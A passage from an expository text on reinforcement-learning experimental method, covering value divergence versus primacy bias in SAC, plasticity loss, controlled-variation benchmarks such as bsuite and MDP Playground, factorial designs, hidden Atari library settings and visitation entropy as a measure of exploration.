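They suspected that the optimiser was amplifying the errors. Adam, the usual choice, computes each update from running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With one type of network unit, switching to a simpler optimiser that lacks the average of squares almost eliminated the divergence, while one that keeps only that average made it worse. With the type used in the main experiments, the optimiser without the average of squares made the actor diverge instead, so the optimiser's role is less certain than the role of untried actions.

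| Test | If the agent overfits early data | If values diverge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a new agent the failed agent's data | It learns | It learns | It learned quickly |
| Check estimates for stored actions after priming | Roughly accurate | Far too high | Far too high |
| Keep the policy near stored actions during priming | No clear prediction | Less divergence | Much less, but some remained |
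| See when ordinary training goes wrong | Early | At any time | At any time |
| Limit the critic's features, without resets | Still fails | Learns | Mostly learned |

### Fixing the values

The last row of the table refers to a change in the critic's design. The critic turns each state and action into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer combines them into a value. Hussing and colleagues rescaled the features so that the list always had length 1:

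$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

The final layer then sets the scale of the values, and the earlier layers can't inflate it. With this change, primed agents on Finger-spin started learning immediately, and their values were about as large as their returns implied.

The larger trial covered 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which an agent learns to move simulated bodies, with ten seeds per task. Rescaling clearly improved on plain SAC at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates, it matched the mean and interquartile mean of SAC with resets at 32. The suite also has very hard tasks with a simulated dog, on which SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while the rescaled critic did well with a single update per step.

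A successful fix is limited evidence for any one mechanism, because the fix can work in more than one way. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers have justified layer normalisation, a similar kind of rescaling, both as a way to stabilise value learning and as a way to keep a network's units from getting stuck at extreme settings where they stop responding to new data. A higher return with normalisation fits either account, but the measurements of the values themselves favour divergence.

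Hussing and colleagues concluded that divergence was a major cause of the failures but might not be the only one. Even with the rescaled critic, performance fell slightly as updates per step rose from 8 to 32, and resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of that drop. Resetting the critic as well helped further, although its values were no longer exploding.

The one exception they followed up was hopper-hop, a one-legged hopping task where SAC with resets beat the rescaled critic. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. Perhaps this made the agent too pessimistic to explore, and resets temporarily relieved the pessimism. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, but it led to a new prediction, that the rescaled agent would do better with one critic. It did, and it also beat full resets. The same change helped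 in only a few tasks and made learning unstable in some others, so the explanation can't account for the remaining benefit of resets in general.

### The dispute since 2024

Much the same group soon made the claim more precise in *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that the main problem is wrong values for actions that the current policy prefers but the agent has not tried. If so, the critic should be less accurate on those actions than on ordinary data that it hasn't trained on, even if values don't explode.

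To test this, they trained an agent on the dog's walking task and held back 5% of its experience. They then reset the simulator to each held-back state, let the current policy choose an action and recorded what happened. The critic's error was larger on held-back data than on training data, as overfitting would predict. It was larger still on the actions chosen by the current policy, which ordinary overfitting doesn't predict.

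Their remedy was to train a model of the environment and use it to replace 5% of each training batch with predicted outcomes of the current policy's actions. The second gap closed. To test whether any extra data would have helped, they also ran a version in which the model predicted the outcomes of random actions. Performance fell to roughly the level of an agent with no model data. This control makes the result convincing because it keeps the amount of extra data the same and changes how the actions are chosen, the one feature claimed to be important.

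Resets barely improved the new method, and Voelcker and colleagues found no evidence that a primacy bias affected it on the control suite. They added that such problems could still occur in other environments or with other networks.

Meanwhile, many researchers had come to treat both explanations as part of a wider problem called plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject, found no agreed definition and offered one. Train the used network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task, and compare their errors:

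$$\text{plasticity loss} = \text{error of used network} - \text{error of fresh network}$$

This defines a symptom that many causes could produce. The survey lists early overfitting as one possible contributor, along with unstable gradients, growing weights and units that have stopped responding.

Researchers still disagree about how well the causes of plasticity loss are understood. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory and proposes a remedy based on them. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measurements correlate with plasticity loss but nobody has clearly identified its causes. They studied PPO, a popular algorithm that learns from its current policy's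 experience instead of a large store of old data, and found that the randomness of the policy strongly affects how much plasticity the network loses. Wrong values for untried actions are unlikely to explain plasticity loss in PPO, so the two lines of work may be about different failures with the same name.

The best evidence that the name covers separate failures comes from Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. Over 612 runs, they compared two symptoms that often appear together. The first is that many of the critic's units go dormant (output almost nothing), and the second is that its values grow out of control. A monitoring program stopped any run in which the critic's error or values exploded.

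On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant at 16 updates per step. The values stayed bounded, the agents kept learning for all 60,000 steps, and the monitor stopped none of them. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the monitor stopped 31 of 64 runs at 4 updates per step. The growth rate of the values between steps 5,000 and 15,000 was a useful predictor of which runs would be stopped. In a random pair of one stopped run and one surviving run, the stopped run had the faster early growth about 78% of the time. The number of dormant units predicted which runs would be stopped no better than chance.

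That supports Hussing and colleagues on the importance of values, but two other results limit their explanation. Resets raised the return on HalfCheetah in all six pairs of runs, even though its values had not exploded, so resets must also help in some other way. The explosions also depended on the size of the network. When Bu and colleagues used very wide critics without normalisation, all ten of their Walker2d runs at 16 updates per step diverged. None of their 24 runs with standard-width networks and smaller training batches diverged over 40,000 steps.

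Layer normalisation prevented divergence on Walker2d in all 32 runs, while 17 of the 32 matching runs without it diverged. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without, so preventing divergence evidently does not ensure good learning.

Bordne and Biedenkapp predicted in advance that if plasticity loss does more harm in noisier environments, methods that preserve plasticity should gain a bigger advantage as noise increases. They added noise to either the agent's observations or its actions in three control tasks, with five seeds per setting. The advantage of resets over plain SAC grew with observation noise, as predicted. Resets also helped when actions were noisy, but their advantage didn't grow as that noise increased.

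The prediction did not distinguish between the two kinds of noise, so this is a partial failure. The successful half is also less convincing because they scaled each score by the best result any method achieved at that noise level. Suppose resets add 100 points at every level, but noise cuts the best result from 500 points above random play to 200. The scaled advantage rises from 0.2 to 0.5 though the actual advantage hasn't changed. Some of the growth was probably real, because plain SAC deteriorated quickly on quadruped-run. On humanoid-walk, all the methods ended up about equal at the highest noise level.

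Their measurements also suggest that there is more than one cause. On quadruped-run with very noisy observations, plain SAC's values diverged dramatically, but on humanoid-walk agents failed without such divergence. Layer normalisation mostly prevented divergence, but agents still lost some plasticity, and it did worse than resets under observation noise. If divergence were the only cause, the two remedies should have worked about equally well.

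The narrow version of the primacy bias, in which the critic fits early data accurately and then can't learn anything else, looks wrong for the cases that Hussing and colleagues examined. Divergence is a cause of failure, and sometimes the decisive one, when SAC makes many updates per sample. But it doesn't explain all the effects of resets, and there is no agreed explanation for the rest.

### How claims escape refutation

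Nikishin and colleagues called their definition of the primacy bias "wide-ranging" and wrote that the bias had several roots and effects, all connected to improper learning from early data. Under this definition, a critic whose values explode after priming is another case of primacy bias, so the Finger-spin result supports the claim instead of counting against it. A definition this broad may help draw attention to a problem, but testing it requires narrowing it first, as Hussing and colleagues did when they took overfitting to mean accurate values on familiar data.

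"This method works because it preserves plasticity" can be just as hard to refute. If the only sign of preserved plasticity is a higher return, the explanation merely repeats the result. Bordne and Biedenkapp avoided this by measuring plasticity separately, from how well the critic could learn small random changes to its own outputs. On walker-run, the easiest of their tasks, agents with more plasticity tended to have slightly lower returns. A researcher who had looked only at returns could not have found that. (Explanations based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence an agent, are often untestable for a similar reason.)

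Claims can also go wrong when researchers adjust them to fit a result. Bu and colleagues started from a theory in which exploding values multiply by a constant factor at each step. The logarithm of those values should then follow a straight line, which can be extended to predict when the run will fail. But the growth slowed, and on Walker2d the extended line typically reached the danger level 32,000 steps too soon. They therefore replaced the line with an increasing curve of any shape, shared by all runs in a given set-up.

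The new model fits better but predicts less. Without further data, it can no longer predict when a run will fail, only that runs with faster early growth should tend to fail sooner. They did, though the order was loose on Walker2d. The model also implies that if two runs have reached the same value by step 15,000, the one that climbed faster should fail first, but the data suggested the opposite. Bu and colleagues reported this contrary result, which leaves the warning signal useful but its explanation uncertain.

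A researcher can revise a claim after seeing the data, as long as they test the new version on different data. Otherwise the test is weak, because a researcher who tries many explanations will usually find one that fits. Bu and colleagues chose the period for measuring early growth after looking at their first 32 Walker2d runs, then kept it fixed for all later runs. The signal still worked, but less well on the later Walker2d runs than on the first 32, so anyone who had seen only those 32 would have overestimated it.

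### The case for less theory

Some researchers doubt that theories should guide the choice of experiments. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, simulated communities of scientists to find out which way of choosing experiments works best. Each scientist collected observations from an artificial world and formed a theory by compressing them with a small neural network. The scientists also shared results or theories with each other.

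Some simulated scientists looked for observations near those their theory already explained well. Others looked near observations it explained badly, or where it disagreed with a colleague's theory. Others sought novelty or chose at random. Over 9,060 simulations, random choice produced the most accurate descriptions of the world. Seeking confirmation was the worst strategy, adding nearly twice as much error as trying to falsify a theory or settle a disagreement.

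The simulated scientists had no way of noticing the advantage of random choice. When Dubova and colleagues scored each theory only on the data collected by the scientist who held it, the ranking mostly reversed, and seeking confirmation ranked first. The scientists who followed their theories had collected narrower observations, which were easier to explain. Random choice kept its advantage even when the scientists could make few observations or began with good theories.

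The journal version appeared in *Collective Intelligence* on February 16, 2026, with the more cautious subtitle "Can random experimental choice lead to better theories?" In *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the paper, Dubova says it is too early for scientists to abandon carefully designed experiments.

Random choice has an advantage in the simulation that it wouldn't have in a dispute about mechanisms. A theory scored well if it described a representative sample of the whole world, which is the kind of sample random choice collects. Hussing and colleagues wanted to know which of two causes produced a particular failure, and a representative sample of ordinary training runs might never have revealed it. They needed an extreme condition that no practitioner would use, with up to 100,000 updates on 1,000 samples. The simulated scientists could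 hardly have designed such a test, because those following a theory mostly picked new observations close to old ones.

Choosing experiments at random also takes some theory. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) describes a hypothetical researcher who studies charts and picks the chart types, the task and the kind of data at random. Somebody still has to use theory to decide which chart types and tasks to pick from. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, objects that there are far too many possible experiments for this approach, and that measuring first and explaining later produces "random walk science".

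Still, Dubova and colleagues describe a danger that RL researchers should recognise from the earlier focus on a few Atari games that suited exploration bonuses. A sensible precaution is to use the theory to choose what to vary and measure, but to draw some environments at random from a broad collection.

*Finding a Balance between Anarchy and Orthodoxy* (Drummond, 2008) argues against requiring every experiment to test a hypothesis. Drummond regards the standard benchmark comparison as a poor form of hypothesis testing, in which the hypothesis is usually just that one algorithm is better than another, but does not think the solution is to make everyone follow a stricter version of the scientific method. Scientists also use experiments to explore ideas and discover relationships, and much of this work would go unpublished under such a requirement.

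This is right about publication, and it doesn't conflict with the procedure above, which applies only when a researcher claims to know why something happens. Hooker, who wanted many more controlled experiments, thought that ideas about which factors matter come from hunches, theory or looking for patterns in data. It is a mistake only to present a pattern found by exploration as if it had passed a test.

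Hussing and colleagues separate an observation from its possible explanation in a list of open problems at the end of their paper. Across the control suite, they noticed that many updates per sample did almost no harm in some tasks, while in others the values diverged even with one. Divergence seemed much more common where early rewards were small and uninformative. They hadn't set out to test this, and the tasks also differ in their bodies, goals and numbers of joints, so any of those differences could be the cause instead. Testing whether early rewards are responsible would require environments that differ only in their early rewards.

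## Building environments that change one factor at a time

An experimenter could test Hussing and colleagues' suspicion about early rewards with two versions of one task. Suppose a simulated arm takes 100 steps to reach a target. In one version it gets a reward of 0.01 on every step as it moves closer, and in the other it gets a reward of 1 on arrival. The arm, the target and the total reward stay the same. Changing one property of the environment while holding the others fixed is called controlled variation.

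Changing one factor often changes another. With γ = 0.99, the steady rewards are worth about 0.63 at the start of the episode and the single late reward about 0.37, so the critic must learn values of different sizes in the two versions. Raising the late reward to about 1.7 would make the starting values match, but the total undiscounted rewards would then differ. For a claim about value estimates, matching the starting values probably makes more sense. Adding a third version of the task, so that both late rewards are tested, would show whether the choice matters.

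### Choosing an environment

A small hand-built environment is the easiest to understand completely. In a gridworld, the experimenter can compute the best attainable value of every square and run hundreds of seeds in an afternoon. But the environment may suit the mechanism being tested too well, a risk also present in the research on exploration bonuses.

A program can generate a family of environments from a list of settings, such as the number of states or the delay before a reward. The experimenter can change one setting and generate many environments at each value, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one map. But the program can vary only the properties its designers thought to include.

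Changing one thing in an existing game preserves the images and strategies that made the original interesting, as well as the familiarity that Castro values. But Atari games are hard to change because their source code is not available. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three of them in *TOYBOX* so that an experimenter can pause a game, edit its state and resume, mainly to test trained agents.

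A rebuilt game may differ from the original in ways nobody intended. To check, Tosch and colleagues trained three algorithms on both versions of each game, with ten seeds per algorithm, and compared the agents' rankings. The rankings roughly agreed for Breakout and the maze game Amidar. In Space Invaders the scores weren't comparable because the rebuilt game has only the first level.

The game can also undo an alteration. In the original Amidar, the enemies seem to follow a fixed list of positions. If an experimenter moved an enemy next to the player, the enemy would jump to the next position on its list one frame later, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores enemies.

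### Changing two factors together

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors. The values a factor can take are its levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. The arm experiment has two factors if the experimenter also varies the number of updates per step. These invented results show the share of runs in which the values diverge:

| | 1 update per step | 32 updates per step |
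|---|---|---|
| Steady rewards | 5% | 15% |
| Late reward | 10% | 60% |

An experimenter who began in the top-left cell and changed one factor at a time would find that extra updates add 10 percentage points and a late reward adds 5. Adding these effects predicts 20% for both changes together, far below the actual 60%. The gap is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other:

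$$(60 - 10) - (15 - 5) = 40 \text{ points}$$

Interactions take many runs to measure because the estimate combines the noise from all four cells. With 50 runs per cell, the standard error of this interaction is about 10 points. With five, it is about 32 points, so an apparent interaction of 40 points could easily be due to chance.

Two factors can also interact on one scale but not on another. If the bottom-right figure were 30%, extra updates would add 10 points in one row and 20 in the other, but they would triple the rate in both. The experimenter should decide beforehand whether the claim is about differences or ratios.

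Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) found in *Revisiting Rainbow* that the choice of optimiser in DQN affects which loss function works best. The loss function is the measure of error that the network learns to reduce. DQN's developers had paired the RMSProp optimiser with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. With the newer Adam optimiser, squared error did much better than the Huber loss in all nine of the small environments they tried. On 60 Atari games, Adam with squared error overwhelmingly beat the original pair. But with RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error, so someone who changed only the loss in the original DQN would have had good reason to keep the Huber loss.

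Full factorial designs quickly become too large. Six factors at three levels each make 729 cells, or 7,290 runs with ten seeds per cell. Changing each factor separately from a default takes only 13 cells but can't reveal interactions. A reasonable compromise is to cross the two or three factors that the claim is about and hold the others at their defaults.

### A scaling test

Sometimes the most informative result is how quickly a task gets harder as one factor increases. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces bsuite, a collection of small experiments built around this idea. One of them, deep sea, tests exploration.

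The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N × N grid. On each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. An agent that moves right on all N steps receives an extra reward of 1, so the best possible return is 0.99. Every other path has a return of zero or slightly less. An agent that learns from the small penalties before it finds the large reward will learn to go left, away from that reward.

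The environment also shuffles the controls. Action 0 means left in some squares and right in others, according to a random but fixed mapping. Without this, an agent that chose one action and repeated it would find the reward half the time, much as group B's agent found a goal by walking along walls.

A policy that chooses at random has a probability of $2^{-N}$ of moving right every time, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average to reach the reward. A systematic explorer that tries at least one new move per episode must find the reward within N(N + 1) episodes, because it can reach N(N + 1)/2 squares and has two actions in each.

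| N | Random policy, average episodes | Systematic explorer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 420 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 930 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 2,550 |

A test at N = 10 alone would be weak, because a random explorer will almost certainly find the reward within the 10,000 episodes that bsuite allows, and a badly tuned systematic explorer might take just as long. But if poor tuning makes an agent ten times slower at every size, its learning time still grows by the same factor as N increases. Going from N = 10 to N = 20 multiplies the random explorer's learning time by about 1,000 and the upper limit on the systematic explorer's learning time by about 4.

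Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms at every even grid size from 10 to 50. Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration, performed well on large grids, but DQN and an actor-critic method called A2C did not. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) describes a later agent that solved the task at size 30.

Slow growth in learning time is good evidence that exploration is directed, but it doesn't show what directs it. Group A could run deep sea with its rarity bonus and again with the bonus on randomly chosen squares. If rarity directs the exploration, learning time should grow slowly in the first case and roughly double with each extra row in the second.

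In another bsuite experiment, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 on the first step and has to repeat it on step N. A2C, using a network with memory, did well up to N = 30 but performed no better than chance beyond that. The cutoff is at 30 because training passed error signals back through exactly 30 steps. An experimenter could confirm this by shortening this window to 20 steps and checking whether the cutoff moves to 20.

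### Suites with adjustable properties

The full bsuite has 468 tasks in seven categories, including exploration, memory and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a reward). Many of its environments come from earlier research and differ from each other in several ways at once. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) objected in *MDP Playground* that experimenters therefore can't adjust the environments' properties individually. Their suite generates environments with separate settings for reward delay, the share of action sequences that earn a reward, random noise, irrelevant inputs and many other properties. A complete DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core.

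Rajan and colleagues showed agents pictures of polygons that represented the states, and shifted, rotated, resized or flipped the pictures at random. Shifting hurt DQN most, which was surprising because the type of network it used is supposed to cope well with shifted images. But there were more possible shifts than rotations or flips, so the number of different pictures was a confounder. They could control the number of possible shifts, and when they allowed fewer, DQN improved, so the number of variants accounts for at least part of the difficulty.

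They also found that two factors interact in a task where the agent pushes an object towards a target: the best length of time to hold each action was inversely related to the largest action allowed. This is probably because the distance the object moves in a step depends on the product of the two. Tuning one alone would therefore give a value that is best only for the chosen setting of the other.

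Researchers have continued to build such suites. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate the best policy first and then build the task around it. A fixed random network gives the ideal action in every state. The agent's action and the ideal one are both lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on the average gap $e$ between them:

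$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 4e)$$

An agent that always chooses 0.5 has an average gap of about 0.25 and earns a reward of about 0, while one with a gap of 0.1 earns 0.6. Because the ideal action is known in every state, an experimenter can calculate exactly how much reward the agent loses at each step. This is impossible in most benchmarks, where nobody knows the best policy.

The suite has six adjustable properties, including the sizes of the state and action, the interval between rewards and the complexity of the ideal policy. Pleiss and colleagues varied one property at a time from a default and trained PPO, SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) with ten seeds. PPO handled long gaps between rewards better than the other two, and SAC was the most robust to large states and actions. TD3 did very well on simple versions, but its performance fell fastest as the state and action grew. They presented these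 results as a check that the suite works, not as discoveries.

The settings are not fully independent, though, because increasing the size of the action also makes rewards rarer at the start of training. An action with more components has more gaps to average, so a random action is less likely to earn a reward. If the ideal actions are spread evenly, an agent acting at random earns some reward on about 44% of steps when the action has one component, 25% with four and under 8% with 16. Rarer early rewards could partly explain TD3's decline. An experimenter could check by adjusting the reward formula to keep the random agent's success rate constant.

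In its default form, the suite also doesn't test planning, because the best action for the current step is always the best in the long run. It therefore has no equivalent of deep sea. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the suite leaves out severe bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) varies only what the agent sees. In its simple platform game, experimenters can change the background, lighting, colours or characters while the physics and rewards stay the same. Any drop in performance must then come from the agent choosing different actions in the same situations. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test conditions. Changes to the background or to the colours and lighting often left PPO unable to finish the level, while changes to the character's appearance did relatively little harm. In some cases the agent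 kept running forward but no longer completed the task, a failure that the return alone could hide.

### The far-room experiment

Jordan and colleagues used their four-rooms gridworld to test the common argument that restarts help agents explore places far from the start. Restarts are episodes that begin in rarely visited squares instead of at the usual start. The experimenters predicted that an agent with restarts would spend more time in the far room than one given only an exploration bonus.

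The layout makes it tempting to stop exploring early. The goal worth 5 is ten steps from the start, and the goal worth 10 is 17 steps away. All the agents received a bonus for taking action $a$ in square $s$:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action there. The experimenters used two bonus sizes, β = 1.5 and β = 5. With β = 5, the first try of an action pays about as much as the nearby goal, and the hundredth pays 0.5. Half the agents also had restarts, which began each episode in square $s$ with probability

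$$\mu(s) = \frac{1/n(s)}{\sum_{s'} 1/n(s')}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the square. Squares that the agent has never visited are left out of the sum and have probability zero.

The experimenters also varied the probability that the environment replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one, because more random moves make the agent more likely to reach the far room by chance. They ran 100 trials of each combination and kept a running average of the share of time spent in the far room. Agents with restarts spent more time there at both bonus sizes and every level of randomness.

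Much of this result follows from the restart rule itself. Suppose the grid has 100 squares, 25 of them in the far room, and that the agent has visited each far-room square 10 times and each of the others 1,000 times. The far room's share of the restart probability is then

$$\frac{25/10}{25/10 + 75/1000} \approx 0.97$$

so 97% of episodes begin there. The agent will spend time in the far room even if it has learned nothing about how to reach it.

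The prediction was unlikely to fail once the agent had been inside the far room, so its success only weakly supports the claim that restarts help agents reach distant places. It could still have failed, because an agent has to enter a square unaided before it can restart there, and it could leave the far room soon after each restart. The time until the agent first enters the far room would be a better measure, because restarts can't put it there before then. Another option is to pause training regularly and count visits in test episodes that all begin at the usual start. Adding agents that restart in any visited square with equal probability would also show whether favouring rarely visited squares matters.

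A second problem affects comparisons between levels of randomness. Jordan and colleagues set the learning step size (how far each new experience moves a value estimate) to a quarter of the random-move probability, so raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.4 would also raise the step size from 0.025 to 0.1. They did this to avoid retuning the agents at each level, and it doesn't undermine the comparison between agents with and without restarts at the same level. But if agents behave differently when moves are more random, the cause could be either the moves or the step size. Keeping the step size constant isn't a perfect solution, because one value may suit some levels better than others. In an environment this small, the experimenters could test several step sizes at each level of randomness.

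### Hidden settings in Atari

The paper describing the far-room experiment at least states how the step size was set. In larger environments, a second factor can change without the experimenter knowing. Researchers usually run Atari games through software libraries, each with its own default settings, and Castro shows that several of these settings have large effects on DQN's scores.

Libraries differ, for example, in whether losing a life ends the episode. It does in CleanRL and StableBaselines3, but in Dopamine and Gymnasium the episode continues by default until the game is over. This changes what the agent learns, because rewards after the end of an episode don't count. Suppose the agent expects to earn 50 more points with its remaining lives. With γ = 0.99, the learning target for the move that lost the life is 49.5 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. If a researcher runs a new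 method in CleanRL and compares it with published DQN scores from Dopamine, the life-loss rule is a confounder. The new method might seem to make agents more careful when the cause is CleanRL's rule.

The set of actions can differ too. An Atari joystick with one button has 18 possible inputs, but many do nothing in a particular game, and most libraries remove the redundant ones by default. This leaves eight in the shooting game Phoenix. An agent that explores at random will waste fewer moves with eight actions than with 18, so an exploration method may have less room to improve on random exploration.

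Frame skip is the number of frames for which the game repeats each action. The usual value is now 4, though the benchmark's creators used 5. Raising it from 4 to 8 changes several things at once. In 200 million frames, the agent makes 25 million decisions instead of 50 million. The last four observations, which the agent normally sees together, cover about twice as much time. The same discount factor also gives weight to rewards further in the future, since 100 decisions now take about 13 seconds instead of 7. To study reaction speed alone, an experimenter would have to adjust the discount, the number of stacked observations and the length of training to compensate.

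The basic precaution is to run every method in the same library and publish all the settings. That removes the confounder, but a method may still interact with the life-loss rule and help only under one version of it. If the claim doesn't mention the rule, at least part of the experiment is worth repeating under the other version.

### Whether small environments are a guide to large ones

Many researchers doubt that results generalize well from small environments to larger ones. Obando-Ceron and Castro tested this by repeating the experiments behind Rainbow, which combines improvements to DQN, on four classic control tasks and five games from MinAtar. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) shrank these Atari games to a 10 × 10 grid, keeping the general rules but making the images much simpler.

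The original Rainbow study needed roughly 34,200 hours on a graphics processor, not counting tuning. Each run on the control tasks took less than two hours on an ordinary processor. The experimenters began with ten runs per method, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be useful, so they increased the number to 100.

The main conclusion held up: combining all the components still produced a better agent overall. But the effects of some individual components did not match the Atari results. Learning the distribution of returns, the idea behind Categorical DQN, sometimes made DQN worse when added on its own, for example on Acrobot (a swinging double pendulum) and Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved performance. Another method, Munchausen RL, had set a record on Atari but brought little improvement on the control tasks.

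Discoveries in small environments have also held in large ones. The advantage of Adam with squared error appeared first on the small tasks and then on the 60 full Atari games. Rajan and colleagues noticed in their toy task that there is a best length of time for an agent to hold each action, so they tuned this time on HalfCheetah and other standard simulated-robot tasks, which doubled performance in some cases. They also used toy environments to trace poor results from one version of Rainbow to a faulty component in a software library, then confirmed the fault in more complex environments. But they warn that toy tasks can support only broad conclusions and that settings tuned on them shouldn't be copied to larger problems.

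A harder test is to use small environments to design the learning algorithm itself. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a computer search developed algorithms on random gridworlds, and the researchers then tried them on ten much harder tasks, including a simulated humanoid. They left the results out of the main paper because they considered the jump unrealistically large. Training on more varied levels may make such jumps easier. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), algorithms developed on a larger number of random levels did better on three of four MinAtar games. Algorithms developed on hand-designed levels also beat those developed on the same number of random levels on three of the four, so the choice of levels matters as well as the number.

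The evidence suggests that small environments are a poor guide to how much a component will help, and sometimes to whether it will help at all. They are more useful for finding out how and when it works. If a component helps on Atari but not on Acrobot, the claim about how it works needs a condition that explains the difference. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest one for a variant of Rainbow that represents the distribution of returns differently. The variant did worse than the original on the control tasks but better on most of the MinAtar games, perhaps because it works better with networks designed for images. The two sets of tasks differ in many other ways, so this is still a hypothesis, but an experimenter could test it by presenting the same control task once as numbers and once as pictures.

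Researchers can also make the same change in a large environment. MDP Playground includes software that adds delays, noise and other difficulties to Atari games and simulated robots. When Rajan and colleagues delayed the rewards in the Atari game Qbert, DQN's scores fell much as they had in the toy tasks. The results were noisier because the game already has delays.

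## Measuring what the mechanism predicts, such as visitation entropy

Group A claimed that its exploration bonus spreads the agent's visits over the whole room. A high return doesn't test this, because an agent can also get one by walking along the walls. Hooker's rule for choosing a measurement is to "measure what is predicted by the model, and nothing more".

In the study of branching rules, both explanations made predictions about the size of the search tree, the set of choices a solver tries. Hooker therefore advised counting the tree's nodes instead of timing the solver, since running time also depends on the computer and the code. One objection is that a solver might get a smaller tree by doing more work at each node, so only running time captures both effects. Hooker replied that researchers who want to explain the combined effect should model it and measure what the model predicts,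 probably the number of terms and formulas the solver deletes.

Return in RL, like running time, ultimately matters most, but it depends on many things besides the mechanism. A claim about exploration mainly predicts where the agent goes, so the experimenter should record which states it visits.

### Visitation entropy

The visitation distribution $d(s)$ is the share of its time that an agent spends in each state $s$. Its entropy measures how evenly the time is spread:

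$$H = -\sum_s d(s) \ln d(s)$$

Suppose an agent spends 70% of its time in one state and 10% in each of three others. Its visitation entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.94 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). An even spread over the four states gives the maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, and staying in one state gives 0. Raising $e$ to the entropy makes it easier to interpret. Here $e^{0.94}$ is about 2.6, so the agent's visits are as spread out as if it had divided its time equally among 2.6 states.

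If those shares came from ten visits and the eleventh is to a fifth state, the entropy rises to 1.16. A second visit to one of the rare states instead raises it to 1.03, and another visit to the most-visited state lowers it to 0.89. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this result and uses it to justify penalising an agent for repeated observations.

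Coverage is a simpler measure, the share of states that the agent has visited at least once. An agent that makes 97% of its visits to one of four states and 1% to each of the others has full coverage but an entropy of only 0.17. In the gridworld experiments of *SUN* (2026), which proposes a new exploration method, every method visited every state, so coverage could not distinguish them, but their entropies differed substantially.

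The experimenter also has to decide which visits to count together. Averaging the entropy of separate episodes can give a very different answer from pooling all the visits first:

| Agent's behaviour over four episodes | Average entropy within an episode | Entropy of pooled visits |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in one state, a different one each time | 0 | 1.39 |
| Divides each episode equally among all four states | 1.39 | 1.39 |
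| Stays in the same state every time | 0 | 0 |

The appropriate figure depends on the claim. Average entropy within episodes is the better test if a method is supposed to make an agent search a whole building in one attempt. Pooled entropy is better when the method is supposed to supply varied training data, because the network learns from all the episodes together.

Two papers can also report different quantities as "visitation entropy" because they weight early and late steps differently. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines a version that weights step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, so wide exploration later on counts for little. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) instead uses the distribution that the agent's visits settle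 into in the long run.

### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how randomly the agent chooses actions in a given state. It is easier to compute than visitation entropy, because the policy gives the probabilities, but it doesn't show where the agent goes. An agent could sweep the nine-by-nine room row by row, always making the same move in the same square. Its policy entropy would be 0, but its visitation entropy would be ln 81, or 4.39, the highest possible. An agent that chooses among four moves at random has the highest possible policy entropy, 1.39, but often doubles back. Away from walls, it needs four times as many steps to double its typical distance from the start.

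When a single policy produced all the visits, a simple formula connects the two measures. The entropy of state-action pairs is

$$H(s,a) = H(s) + \sum_s d(s)\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

where the last term is the average policy entropy over the states the agent visits. A rise in state-action entropy could therefore mean that the agent reached more states, or only that it acted more randomly in the same ones. Reporting the parts separately avoids the ambiguity. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a study of robot navigation, gives state, action and joint entropy for each way of collecting data.

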